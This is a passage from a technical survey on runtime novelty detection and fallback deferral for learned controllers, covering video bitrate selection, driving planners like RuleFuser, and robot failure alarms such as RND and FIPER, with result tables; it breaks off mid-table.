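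For the ensembles, the system computes the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps and hands over if this variance exceeds a threshold a set number of times in a row. Taken literally, this rule could miss strong but steady disagreement, because variance measures how much the disagreement fluctuates. Five readings of 0.9 have a variance of zero and wouldn't trigger a handover, while readings that alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 might.

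Rotman and colleagues give no rule for switching back to Pensieve. If the handover lasts until the end of the video, a false alarm in the second minute loses Pensieve's advantage for the rest of the session. The driving system of Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, could return control to the learned policy within half a second. Yan and colleagues note that measured streaming speed varies with file size, so the detector's readings after a handover would partly reflect Buffer-Based's choices. A rule for switching back to Pensieve would have to account for this.

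A message filter has less to gain from smoothing. Most of its messages come from unrelated senders, so two unfamiliar messages reveal little about a third. If the filter waited for three unfamiliar messages in a row before deferring to simple rules, the classifier would decide the first two. In streaming, a similar delay causes a few seconds of poor video, but in a payment system it could let two frauds through. Smoothing might still make sense within a single account or conversation.

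### Matching the detectors on familiar data

The experiment used six datasets. Two were recordings from mobile networks, 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium. The other four were speeds drawn at random from two gamma distributions, a logistic distribution and an exponential distribution. Rotman and colleagues trained on each dataset and tested on all six, which gave 6 familiar pairs and 30 mismatched ones.

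Only two of the 30 mismatched pairs, Norway to Belgium and the reverse, are between real networks. The rest involve synthetic data, in which each speed is independent of the one before, whereas real connections usually have slow and fast periods. The results are therefore better evidence about drastic changes than about the gradual drift likely in deployment.

A detector that always hands over to the buffer rule can do well on unfamiliar data, but it gives up Pensieve's advantage on familiar data. To compare the three signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues matched their QoE on familiar data. They fixed the novelty detector's settings, measured the resulting QoE, and then tuned the two ensembles' thresholds to reach the same QoE, separately for each training dataset.

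On all six familiar datasets, the versions with deferral scored higher than Buffer-Based and lower than Pensieve alone, so false alarms reduced Pensieve's lead but never eliminated it. Versions with equal QoE can still differ in their number of false alarms, because a handover doesn't lower QoE when Buffer-Based would choose an equally good bitrate. The method also compares the signals at only one level of caution, and a different level might rank them differently.

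### Results on mismatched networks

QoE can be positive or negative, and its size depends on the network. Rotman and colleagues therefore converted it to a common scale:

score = (system's QoE − Random's QoE) / (Buffer-Based's QoE − Random's QoE)

Random chooses each bitrate at random. A score of 0 means that a system matched Random, and a score of 1 means that it matched Buffer-Based. If Random's QoE is −2 and Buffer-Based's is 1, a system with a QoE of −3.5 scores −0.5.

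On mismatched pairs, Pensieve alone usually scored below 1 and sometimes below 0. All three signals improved its worst, mean and median scores, but to different degrees:

| Signal | Worst score | Mean score | Median score | Best score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | Highest of the three | Highest of the three | Similar to value ensemble | Below value ensemble | Under 8 seconds |
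| Value ensemble | Below novelty detector | Below novelty detector | Similar to novelty detector | Highest of the three | About 4 hours per critic |
| Policy ensemble | Far below the others | Below 0 | Slightly above the others | Below value ensemble | About 8 hours per policy |

The novelty detector was the safest choice and took by far the least time to train. Training five critics one after another would take about 20 hours, and five policies about 40. The value ensemble had the best single result, probably because it sometimes left Pensieve in control on a new network that Pensieve could handle. Each signal took at most about 4 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible when a chunk lasts four seconds.

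The policy ensemble had a good median but a mean worse than random choice, so it must have failed badly on some pairs. Rotman and colleagues suspect the cause is in training. Two good policies can still choose differently. For example, one might build up a large buffer before raising the bitrate, while another raises it early and accepts a smaller buffer. Such policies disagree even on familiar networks, so the ensemble needs a threshold that allows some disagreement to match the novelty detector's QoE there. The same threshold also allows disagreement on unfamiliar networks. The slides for the same work, *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems* (2020), add that good policies may choose different actions while the values remain similar.

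This explanation is a conjecture, and it may not apply to content filters. A message usually has one correct label, so well-trained classifiers are less likely to disagree while all being right. The poor result for the policy ensemble is therefore only weak evidence against using disagreement among spam classifiers. The value ensemble also has no obvious counterpart in a message filter, which has no future rewards to estimate.

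Disagreement can also miss a change in what follows a familiar input. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examined an ensemble of networks that predict what will happen next from the same fixed image features. The networks disagreed more after a change in lighting, but not when the same action in the same situation began to have a different result. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of detecting such changes, but it too advises against treating disagreement as a complete measure of abnormality. In streaming, a familiar pattern of speeds might begin to precede long outages. A novelty detector that receives only the speeds would probably miss this as well, until the outages appeared in its readings.

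### Intervening on risk: REGUARD

An unfamiliar network may cause Pensieve no trouble, and Pensieve can also make mistakes on familiar ones. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, addressed both problems with REGUARD, a system that intervenes where it predicts a bad decision. It prepares its rules in advance:

1. A search program varies the connection's speed to find conditions with high regret, the gap between the best achievable QoE and Pensieve's. To estimate the best, it tries every sequence of bitrates for the next few chunks. An outage that defeats every method produces little regret, so the search ignores it.
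2. The system compares Pensieve's choices with the better ones and labels each state "back off", "push harder" or "abstain".
3. A learning program turns the labels into short rules, with limits taken from the range of values in normal traffic.

One of the rules keeps the bitrate below 0.75 Mbps if the buffer and a recent download speed are in their lowest tenth, a recent download delay is in its highest twentieth, and a medium-quality version of the next chunk is unusually large. An engineer can see from such a rule what the problem is and how to correct it, but not from a novelty score.

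During streaming, the rules set a lowest and a highest allowed bitrate. If Pensieve's choice is within these limits, REGUARD leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, REGUARD selects the allowed bitrate that Pensieve gives the highest probability. For example, if Pensieve gives 60% to 1.85 Mbps, 30% to 0.75 Mbps and 10% to 0.3 Mbps, and the rules allow at most 0.75 Mbps, the player requests 0.75 Mbps. Buffer-Based never takes over, and REGUARD needs no rule for switching back because it checks each chunk separately.

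On unfamiliar inputs, a novelty detector hands over to Buffer-Based by default, while REGUARD leaves Pensieve in control unless a rule matches. If a connection is much faster than any in the training data, the novelty detector might therefore hand over for no benefit. But it might also catch a new kind of failure that matches none of REGUARD's rules. REGUARD has the advantage on familiar inputs, because a novelty detector isn't designed to intervene there.

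The first set of rules removed 85% of Pensieve's performance gap on the kind of conditions the search had found, and 75% on randomly generated conditions. It also removed 19% on normal recordings, which suggests it corrected some mistakes on familiar inputs. Retraining Pensieve on difficult conditions, instead of adding rules, increased its gap on normal recordings by up to 24%.

On conditions from Indago, another search tool, the rules removed only 22% of the gap. This doesn't necessarily mean they generalise badly, because the gap was smaller to begin with. On the logarithmic scale Hè and colleagues use, where each extra point means a tenfold increase, the average gap was 1.29 on Indago's conditions and 1.09 on normal recordings, compared with 4.84 on REGUARD's own conditions.

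They then searched for conditions that still defeated the protected system, and learned a new set of rules from all the failures found so far. After one round, the search still found an average gap of 1.93, about seven times the normal gap on an ordinary scale. After three rounds, the average gap was 1.24, about 1.4 times the normal gap. The first set of rules had therefore missed some serious failures.

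The starting gap was so large partly because some conditions were extreme. In the worst mismatch, Pensieve requested 4.3 Mbps video on a 0.001 Mbps connection, where the best choice was 0.3 Mbps. On that connection, a four-second chunk takes 20 minutes to download at the lower quality and nearly five hours at the higher one, so the video is unwatchable either way. A novelty detector would probably have flagged this connection too, because Mao and colleagues had left recordings with speeds below 0.2 Mbps out of Pensieve's original data.

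A similar method for a message filter would search for messages that the classifier gets wrong and derive rules from them. Those errors would be harder to identify because people would have to supply the correct labels, whereas a streaming simulator can replay the same connection at other bitrates and compare the scores.

Other recent systems check each request against a forecast. *SafeSABR* (2026) predicts how much data a Starlink satellite connection can safely carry. If the requested bitrate would drain the buffer too far, the system lowers it to the highest safe bitrate, or to the lowest available if none is safe.

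*SafeLink-Agent* (2026) tested how cautious such a check should be. With the learned controller SABR, extending the check to respond to low buffers and risky link conditions reduced the share of sessions with severe problems from 12.33% to 11.01%. The stricter check intervened in 12.48% of decisions instead of 11.26%, and average QoE fell by about 0.9%. With Pensieve, adding a check reduced severe problems and raised average QoE compared with having none, because avoiding long stalls improved QoE more than the lower picture quality reduced it.

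## Mixing a learned driving planner with traffic rules

Most of the systems so far give each decision to either the learned model or the fallback. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) combines the two for self-driving cars. A learned planner and a rule-based planner score the same list of candidate paths, the system adds the scores, and the car takes the path with the highest total. The learned planner's scores are larger in scenes that resemble its training data, so it has more influence there.

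### Adding rule counts and evidence

The rule-based planner checks each candidate path against seven rules. In order of importance, the car should avoid collisions, stay on the road, obey traffic lights, keep to the speed limit, make progress, stay near its route and point along it. A path may break a less important rule to satisfy a more important one, for instance by speeding to avoid a collision. Each path k gets an overall reward R_k, which determines its share of a fixed budget B:

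rule count for path k = B × exp(R_k / ζ) / Σ exp(R_j / ζ)

The sum runs over all the paths. A small ζ gives almost the whole budget to the best path, and a large ζ spreads it more evenly. Each rule count is a pseudo-count, but unlike the ones from game exploration, it stands for imaginary examples in which that path was the right choice. The neural network then adds its evidence, an estimate of how many training examples from similar scenes support each path.

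Adding the two is a standard step in Bayesian statistics. A Dirichlet distribution describes a belief about the probabilities of several options, using one number per option that works like a count. With the numbers 70, 20 and 10, the expected probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the belief is as firm as if it rested on 100 observations. To update it, one adds the new observations to the old numbers. For example:

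| | Slow down | Continue | Change lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule counts | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Evidence in a familiar scene | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| **Total in the familiar scene** | 80 | **100** | 20 |
| Evidence in an unfamiliar scene | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| **Total in the unfamiliar scene** | **71** | 28 | 11 |

The network favors continuing by the same proportions in both scenes. It has enough evidence to outweigh the rules only in the familiar scene, so the car slows down in the unfamiliar one.

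If E is the total evidence, the learned planner's weight in the mixture is E / (B + E), which is 50% in the example's familiar scene and 9% in the unfamiliar one. The weight changes smoothly, but the car can follow only one path, so its choice still flips at some point. If the evidence shrinks in proportion, the car continues until the total falls below about 71. With rule counts of 50, 40 and 10, it would continue until the total fell below about 14. The switching point therefore depends on how strongly the rule counts favour the rules' choice, which a plain count threshold does not take into account.

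The network also makes a small correction to the winning path after the rules have scored it. So even when the rules determine the choice in an unfamiliar scene, the network can still change the result.

A message filter could use the same sum with two options, "allow" and "block". It could also vary the budget, which RuleFuser keeps the same in every scene. A banned phrase might add 90 counts to "block" and 10 to "allow", while a message that matched no rule might add only one count to each. The blocklist would then mainly affect the messages it covers, but the classifier's evidence, however slight, would decide a strange message that matched no rule.

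### Estimating evidence with a normalizing flow

Because traffic scenes never repeat exactly, RuleFuser estimates the evidence with a method adapted from Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann's *Posterior Network* (2020):

1. A neural network compresses the scene and one candidate path into a short list of numbers, z.
2. A normalizing flow calculates the density p(z), which is high where training examples are closely packed.
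3. The evidence for the path is N × p(z), where N is the number of training examples.

A normalizing flow starts with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and reshapes it in reversible steps to fit the training data. The density is adjusted for how much each step stretches or squeezes the space. If a step stretches a region to twice its length, the density there halves, which keeps the total probability at 1. The flow can therefore raise the evidence near the training data only by lowering it elsewhere. Charpentier and colleagues point out that some earlier methods had no such limit and could assign arbitrarily high evidence to inputs unlike anything in training. Unlike Posterior Network, those methods also needed examples of unfamiliar inputs for training.

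Like the pseudo-counts from games, the evidence is not a literal number of examples. If 100 examples lie evenly along a line 2 units long, the density is 0.5 and the evidence is 50. If the line is half a unit long, the density is 2 and the evidence is 200. The rules' budget therefore has to suit the network. Patrikar and colleagues tried 15 budgets, which required no retraining, and selected the one with the best safety score on separate data from the training city.

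The limit on total density applies only to the compressed numbers z. If an unfamiliar scene has almost the same z as a familiar one, as with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' test, the evidence will still be high. Charpentier and colleagues compress the inputs because density models of raw images sometimes fail to recognise unfamiliar ones.

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, found that Posterior Network did poorly on a harder image task. They trained it on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then tested how well its evidence separated new photographs of these from pictures of house numbers. It scored 0.776, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an ensemble scored 0.963. Posterior Network also labelled 82% of the new animal and vehicle photographs correctly, compared with 96% for the ensemble.

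Their own method trains the classifier and the density model separately, and then calculates

count for a label = N × density of the input × classifier's probability for the label

This scored 0.966 on the same test and classified 95% of the familiar photographs correctly. It would suit a message filter well because it can work with any existing classifier. Carlotti and colleagues also proved that a popular type of evidential classifier, which has no density model, can end up with a total count that depends on a training setting and not on the amount of data, which would make the total useless for deferral.

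### Tests in Boston and Singapore

Patrikar and colleagues trained RuleFuser on recorded drives from Boston and tested it on other Boston drives and on drives from Singapore, then repeated the experiment with the cities reversed. Traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, the roads have a different layout, and the recordings average 3.2 neighbouring vehicles per scene, compared with 11.3 in Boston. For comparison, they tested the rule-based planner alone and a learned planner with the same network but equal rule counts for every path.

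Their safety score is 0 for a plan that stays on the road and hits nothing, 33 for one that only leaves the road, 67 for one that only collides, and 100 for one that does both. The averages are low because most plans are safe, and a lower average is better:

| Training city | Test city | Learned planner | Rule-based planner | RuleFuser | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 10.4 million |
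| Boston | Singapore | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 3.5 million |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.07 million |
| Singapore | Boston | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 million |

RuleFuser had the best safety score in all four tests. When Singapore was the unfamiliar city, its score was 58% better than the learned planner's, but using the rules alone would have given most of that gain. RuleFuser's plans collided in 0.34% of scenes, compared with 0.36% for the rule-based planner's. When Boston was the unfamiliar city, using the rules alone would have gained nothing, but RuleFuser improved on both planners by about 19%, probably because the two planners made their mistakes in different scenes.

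Total evidence fell by two thirds in the move from Boston to Singapore, but by only a fifth from Singapore to Boston. If the rules' budget equals the average evidence in the training city, the rules have half the weight there. At the new city's average evidence, their weight would rise to 75% in Singapore but only to 56% in Boston. The measure thus responded weakly to the move from Singapore's light traffic to Boston's much denser traffic, which one might expect to be the more dangerous direction.

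The gain in safety made the car drive less like a human. These are the average distances, in metres, between the planned path and the one the human driver took:

| Test | Learned planner | RuleFuser | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, familiar | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Singapore, unfamiliar | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Singapore, familiar | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Boston, unfamiliar | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.04 |

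Whichever city it was trained in, RuleFuser lost more similarity to human driving there than in the unfamiliar city. The opposite would be preferable, since the learned planner should outweigh the rules in familiar scenes. The result is probably due to Patrikar and colleagues choosing the budget for safety alone, because a large budget gives the rules considerable weight everywhere.

They also tested a version that predicts the movements of other vehicles. In Singapore, which was unfamiliar to the learned predictor, its top choice left the road in 0.90% of cases, compared with 0.01% for the rule-based predictor and 0.51% for the combination. The evidence had fallen by more than two thirds here too, but the learned predictor kept enough influence that the combination's top choice still left the road more than half as often as the learned predictor's.

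### A fallback that collides more often

The rule-based planner left the road less often than the learned one in every test, but in Boston its plans collided more often. They collided in 1.12% of scenes, compared with 0.76% for the learned planner trained there and 1.05% for the learned planner trained in Singapore, for which Boston was unfamiliar. Patrikar and colleagues had expected the rule-based planner to be safer than the learned one.

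They traced the problem to the rule-based planner's forecast, which assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current speed. In one scene, a vehicle behind the car was speeding up. The planner did not predict this, so the car moved forward too slowly and was hit. The rule "avoid collisions" was sound, but the planner applied it to a poor forecast. Staying on the road doesn't require forecasting other vehicles' speeds, which explains why the rules did better there.

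The test may exaggerate this weakness. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so a driver behind it who would have braked in reality drove into it. A planner that moves off more slowly than the human did is especially prone to such collisions. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a fallback is safe because people wrote its rules. A payment filter might have a sensible rule against sending money to known fraudsters and still let fraud through if its list of accounts is out of date.

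### Ordinary scenes in an unfamiliar city

Many scenes in an unfamiliar city are ordinary. Patrikar and colleagues give the example of driving straight along a lane, which is much the same in Boston and Singapore. A system that switched to the rules throughout Singapore would lose the learned planner's skill in these scenes. RuleFuser estimates the evidence for each path in each scene, so the learned planner can lose influence at an unusual junction without losing it in a quiet lane.

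To check whether weighting by familiarity helps, they compared RuleFuser with a mixture that gave the learned planner the same weight in every scene. They tried a range of weights and budgets, and RuleFuser offered the better trade-off between safety and closeness to human driving in both experiments. This supports weighting by familiarity, but the comparison pools the familiar and unfamiliar cities, so the size of the benefit in unfamiliar scenes is unclear.

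A message filter has ordinary cases of this kind too. The first customer from Iceland may just want to know when a parcel will arrive, and a classifier whose features capture the meaning of a message could have plenty of evidence about such questions. With the same features, the classifier could also assign high evidence to a fraudulent message disguised as a colleague's note.

### Closed-loop tests

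RuleFuser's plans covered three seconds, and the car never drove them. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows its plan and then plans again from its new position, so errors can build up. Patrikar and colleagues left closed-loop testing for future work.

*Mosaic* reports closed-loop results for a different combination, which chooses between the rule-based PDM-Closed and a mostly learned planner, FlowDrive*, by predicting how well each path will turn out rather than by measuring familiarity. On the benchmark of unusual situations, PDM-Closed scored 41.23, FlowDrive* 44.05 and the combination 54.10. In ten scenes with crashed cars in the way, each planner alone scored zero and the combination scored 29.80. Choosing by predicted outcome may therefore work at least as well as choosing by familiarity, if the predictions are good.

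In a larger set of 1,118 ordinary scenarios, *Mosaic* caused 16 collisions with its shared collision check and 40 without it. The check assumes other vehicles keep a constant speed, and its designers attributed four of the 16 collisions to this assumption and noisy detection of other vehicles.

One remedy is to give the rules a better forecast. In one test, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* connected sixteen rule-based planners to the vehicle detections and forecasts of UniAD, a learned driving system. Nine scored higher in closed loop than UniAD's own planner, and the best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. The improvement was large with oncoming cars, but there was none with cars that steered straight at the vehicle. Sharing the forecast also makes the fallback less independent, because a wrong forecast in an unfamiliar scene now affects both planners.

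The ranking of rules and learned planners also depends on the simulator. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) made the surrounding traffic react more realistically, rule-based planners scored lower, and so did a hybrid that relied on rules to refine its plans. *CaRL* (2025) reports a purely learned planner that beat PDM-Closed whether or not the traffic reacted to the car.

### Other ways to set the weights

A gradual handover can also depend on something other than familiarity. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a highway overtaking system that gives more weight to a rule-based planner when the best plans from the previous step differ widely, which can also happen in familiar but unpredictable traffic. A learned model also simulates every proposed plan, including those from the rules, and discards any it predicts to be too risky. If this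 model is wrong about an unfamiliar scene, it could reject the safest plan.

*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) combines a learned robot policy with a hand-written controller, giving more influence to whichever is more certain. *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* (2021) applies the same idea to physical robots. If both outputs are bell curves, multiplying them gives an average weighted by certainty. For example, if the controller proposes a speed of 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and the learned policy proposes 0.6 with a variance of 0.03, the result is 0.3. Averaging works for speeds, but it can cause a collision when one system proposes passing an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. RuleFuser avoids this by choosing one complete path from its list.

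Engineers can also build the rules into the learned model. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) first trains a predictor on artificial labels derived from traffic rules. The rules' influence is then not set separately, so changing it would probably mean retraining the model.

Carmakers are starting to sell systems that pair learned and conventional software. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a learned driving system alongside a conventional safety system. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists a "policy and safety evaluator" as a component. Neither account explains how the software divides control between the two systems, so the car is not yet evidence for weighting them by how familiar the situation is.

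Patrikar and colleagues suggested adding each planner's past performance to the evidence. A later paper, *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (Tong, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), weights predictors entirely by performance. It combines a rule-based predictor with three learned ones, trained in Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas. At each step, the system compares the predictors' forecasts with what the other vehicles did and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. In Pittsburgh and on a separate dataset, both unfamiliar to the learned predictors, the mixture did at least as well as the best single predictor.

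This approach can detect that the rules are the weaker system, which RuleFuser cannot do once its budget is fixed. But it needs rapid feedback. Tong and colleagues get the correct answer at the next time step, while a message filter may wait weeks for a fraud report or never receive one. The approach also learns which predictor has been best recently, which may not help with the first unfamiliar scene.

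## Random network distillation as an alarm for images and robots

Unlike an exploration bonus, an alarm on a deployed model has to be right about a single input, or at least a single run. Researchers first tried RND as an alarm on images, where it failed badly in some cases that seemed easy, and later on robots.

### House numbers that seem more familiar than the training data

An older way to catch unfamiliar inputs was to fit a density model to the training data and refuse to classify anything with a low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured how many bits the model needed to encode each color value in a picture, where fewer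 bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits per value and SVHN photographs only 2.39, a gap of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in each picture. A deferral rule based on this density would have sent the CIFAR-10 photographs to the fallback before the house numbers.

The same thing happened when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and when they used other kinds of density model, including PixelCNN, which researchers had used for pseudo-counts in games. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had the higher density throughout. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the foreign data are simpler than the training data.

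Nalisnick and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the averages and variances of the data. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in the training pictures follows a bell curve centered on zero with a spread of 1, and a foreign dataset has the same average but half the spread. The foreign pictures lie closer to the peak of the curve, so their log density is higher by about 0.54 bits per number, although hardly any training picture looks like them. A density model of mail might similarly give a high density to a short, bland message unlike any in the archive.

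### Training RND on blurred images

RND has the same weakness, even though it has no density model. Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, trained it on CIFAR-10 and found that its error was lower on blurred copies of the photographs than on the originals. In about 79% of comparisons, a house number also got a lower novelty score than a new CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit test, where RND's error fell as the number of examples rose, was therefore a poor guide to other images.

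Their remedy, SVD-RND, teaches the predictor that blurred images are different:

1. Break each colour channel of a training image into a sum of simple patterns, and discard the weakest ones. What remains is a blurred copy. In one CIFAR-10 version, they discarded 28 patterns out of at most 32.
2. Set up two fixed random networks instead of one.
3. Train the predictor to imitate the first network on original images and the second on blurred ones.
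4. Score a new image by the predictor's error against the first network.

On a simple or blurry image, the predictor tends to imitate the second network, so its error against the first is large. Choi and Chung set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and measured the share of foreign images that the detector caught:

| Training images | Foreign images | Plain RND | SVD-RND |
|---|---|---|---|
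| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.8% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rooms and outdoor scenes | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| TinyImageNet (varied objects) | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 92.6% |
| Rooms and outdoor scenes | CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 62.1% |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 23.1% | 89.7% |

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the amount of blur using validation images from the foreign datasets, which nobody has in deployment. When they used three evenly spaced levels of blur, chosen from the training images alone, the detector trained on CIFAR-10 still caught 94.4% of the house numbers and 82.7% of the scenes. With four levels, it caught 94.1% and 95.4%.

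The method relies on a guess, made in advance, about what unfamiliar images will be like. Rotated training images worked better than blurred ones for telling CIFAR-10 from faces (93.7%), but with CIFAR-10 as the training set they caught only 23.5% of the house numbers. The guess may also cause false alarms. Among new CIFAR-10 photographs, SVD-RND gave its highest scores to blurry or barely recognisable ones, some of which a classifier may handle well. For a message filter, it isn't obvious what the equivalent of blur would be.

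### A green towel

Robots that learn by imitation copy recorded human demonstrations, and they can fail when the scene differs from the recordings. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared RND with eight other scores as an alarm for such robots, with every score trained only on successful runs. In simulation, RND was among the three most accurate scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. Only logpZO, a density score based on a normalizing flow, did better, with 11.

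Xu and colleagues tested such alarms on real robots in unfamiliar scenes. One robot had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels and was given a green one. Another had to fold a crumpled towel that had a blue spatula lying next to it. The robots often failed, but they sometimes succeeded. With thresholds set on familiar scenes, most of the methods raised too many false alarms, sometimes flagging nearly every successful run. Setting the thresholds on successful runs with the new towel reduced the problem, but that requires collecting successes in each new situation beforehand.

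Some changes harm performance more than others. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot policy succeeded in 79% of its usual simulated tasks. Moving the camera cut this to 34%, but new lighting left it at 60% and a new layout of objects at 64%. Even an alarm that detected every lighting change would be wrong 60% of the time if its warnings were treated as predictions of failure.

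### Combining novelty with hesitation

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmless novelty from approaching failure. Their system, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action also appears uncertain.

To measure familiarity, it runs RND on the policy's internal features. The policy's image network produces these features by compressing the camera picture into a list of numbers. The predictor trains on 50 successful runs in simulation, or 10 on a real robot.

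To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples 30 to 256 possible plans from the policy at once, depending on the task. It divides the space around the robot into cells and calculates the entropy of the planned positions, which measures how widely they scatter over the cells. If half of 32 plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and each half falls in a single cell, the entropy is 1 bit. If all 32 fall in different cells, it is 5 bits. Variance would be a worse measure, because it is also high when the plans cluster tightly around two good options.

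FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so one odd camera frame does not set off the alarm. It compares both sums with thresholds set using the successful runs, and these thresholds can change during a run.

There were three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). To cause failures, the researchers changed the sizes of objects, their starting positions or the targets. These are the averages over the five tasks. Accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, and the last column gives the time of the first alarm in the failures caught, as a share of the longest allowed run:

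| Alarm | Basis | Accuracy | Failures caught | False alarms | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | Distance to clusters of features | 61% | 99% | 76% | 9% |
| logpZO | Density of features | 69% | 55% | 16% | 35% |
| RND-A | RND on planned actions | 62% | 43% | 20% | 34% |
| STAC | Agreement between successive plans | 68% | 52% | 17% | 42% |
| RND alone | RND on features | 67% | 89% | 55% | 18% |
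| Entropy alone | Scatter of plans | 74% | 92% | 44% | 25% |
| FIPER | RND and entropy | 78% | 92% | 35% | 30% |

RND alone gave early warnings but flagged more than half of the successful runs. FIPER was the most accurate but still flagged about a third of them. All the figures are probably a little optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and type of threshold based on its results on these same tasks.

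### What each part contributed

Requiring both signals greatly reduced false alarms. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, with the same type of threshold, the system caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

The contribution of RND is less certain. In the three simulated tasks, which had 1,500 test runs in total, adding RND to the entropy score raised accuracy by one percentage point in sorting and not at all in the other two. Nearly all of its benefit came from the real tasks, which had 20 test runs each. In the chair task, accuracy rose from 80% to 96%, but only about 13 runs were successful, so the improvement amounts to four or five fewer false alarms. The false-alarm rate of RND alone also varied widely in this task, averaging 39% with a standard deviation of 30 points across five repetitions with different random numbers.

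With a window of a single step, the alarms flagged most successful runs. Adding up scores from the start of a run improved accuracy, but the alarms came late. Römer and colleagues attribute this to failed runs lasting longer and so building up higher totals. *EgoOddball* (2026) describes the same problem in other robot monitors and cites a study in which a plain counter separated failed from successful runs perfectly. FIPER's windows do not fully avoid this problem. Its best window lengths were 25 and 50 steps, but no run in the chair task lasted more than 22, so the window covered the whole run in that task.

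The type of threshold mattered about as much as the choice of score. With a stricter type, FIPER flagged only 16% of successful runs, but it caught 72% of failures instead of 91%, and the first alarm came 47% of the way through instead of 30%. The stricter type's guarantee on the rate of false alarms holds only for runs in familiar conditions. Römer and colleagues used the same runs to train RND and set its threshold. Since RND's error is usually lower on its own training data, this probably made the threshold too low and added false alarms.

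A message filter could also require two signals, deferring to simple rules only when a message is unfamiliar and the classifier is unsure. That would prevent many false alarms, but it would let through polite fraud that the classifier confidently allows.

### Features or formula?

Römer and colleagues report that RND did significantly worse on raw camera images than on the policy's features, but they give no figures. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that the policy's image network has learned to ignore details that don't matter for the task, such as visual noise. This result may not show that the choice of features matters more than the novelty formula.

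The other evidence doesn't settle this. *SAFE* (2025) compared several formulas on the same internal features of large robot models that follow instructions in everyday language. On tasks the detectors hadn't been trained on, a nearest-neighbour distance scored 73.9 on average, logpZO 71.0, RND 66.0 and the cluster distance 58.4, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Changing only the formula therefore shifted the average score by more than 15 points. SVD-RND made an even larger difference by changing only how RND trains on the same images.

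On the other hand, RND's score in *SAFE* ranged from 46.9 with one robot model to 81.6 with another on the same set of tasks. Better features could explain the gap, but the two models also fail in different ways. To properly compare the effects of formula and features, a study would have to try every formula with every set of features on the same recorded runs. These results do show that either choice can determine whether the alarm is useful.

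The best detector in *SAFE* was a small network trained on the same features from both successful and failed runs, rather than a novelty measure. It scored 78.0 on new tasks. If a filter has records of its classifier's past mistakes, learning from them may work better than measuring novelty alone.

### RND on entirely new tasks

*OLED* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested RND under harder conditions. The detectors had not been trained on any of the test tasks, and they could use only camera images, not the policy's internal features, so RND ran on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network.

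Their own detector, OLED, uses written rules that a language model drafts in advance from descriptions of other tasks. For instance, a rule against dropping things specifies when it applies (the robot is carrying an object), what breaks it (the object falls before a proper release) and what is acceptable (setting the object down on the way). During the run, a vision model called Jev judges whether the camera images show a violation and whether the robot has reached its goals.

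Each cell gives accuracy, calculated as for FIPER, followed in brackets by the percentages of failures caught and of successful runs flagged:

| Detector | LIBERO-Pro (simulated) | ViFailBack (real) | SAFE-WidowX (real) | SAFE-Franka (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 55.3 (100, 89) | 47.5 (26, 31) | 49.9 (42, 42) | 48.1 (35, 39) |
| LogpZO | 61.5 (100, 77) | 38.5 (50, 73) | 45.7 (16, 24) | 46.4 (36, 44) |
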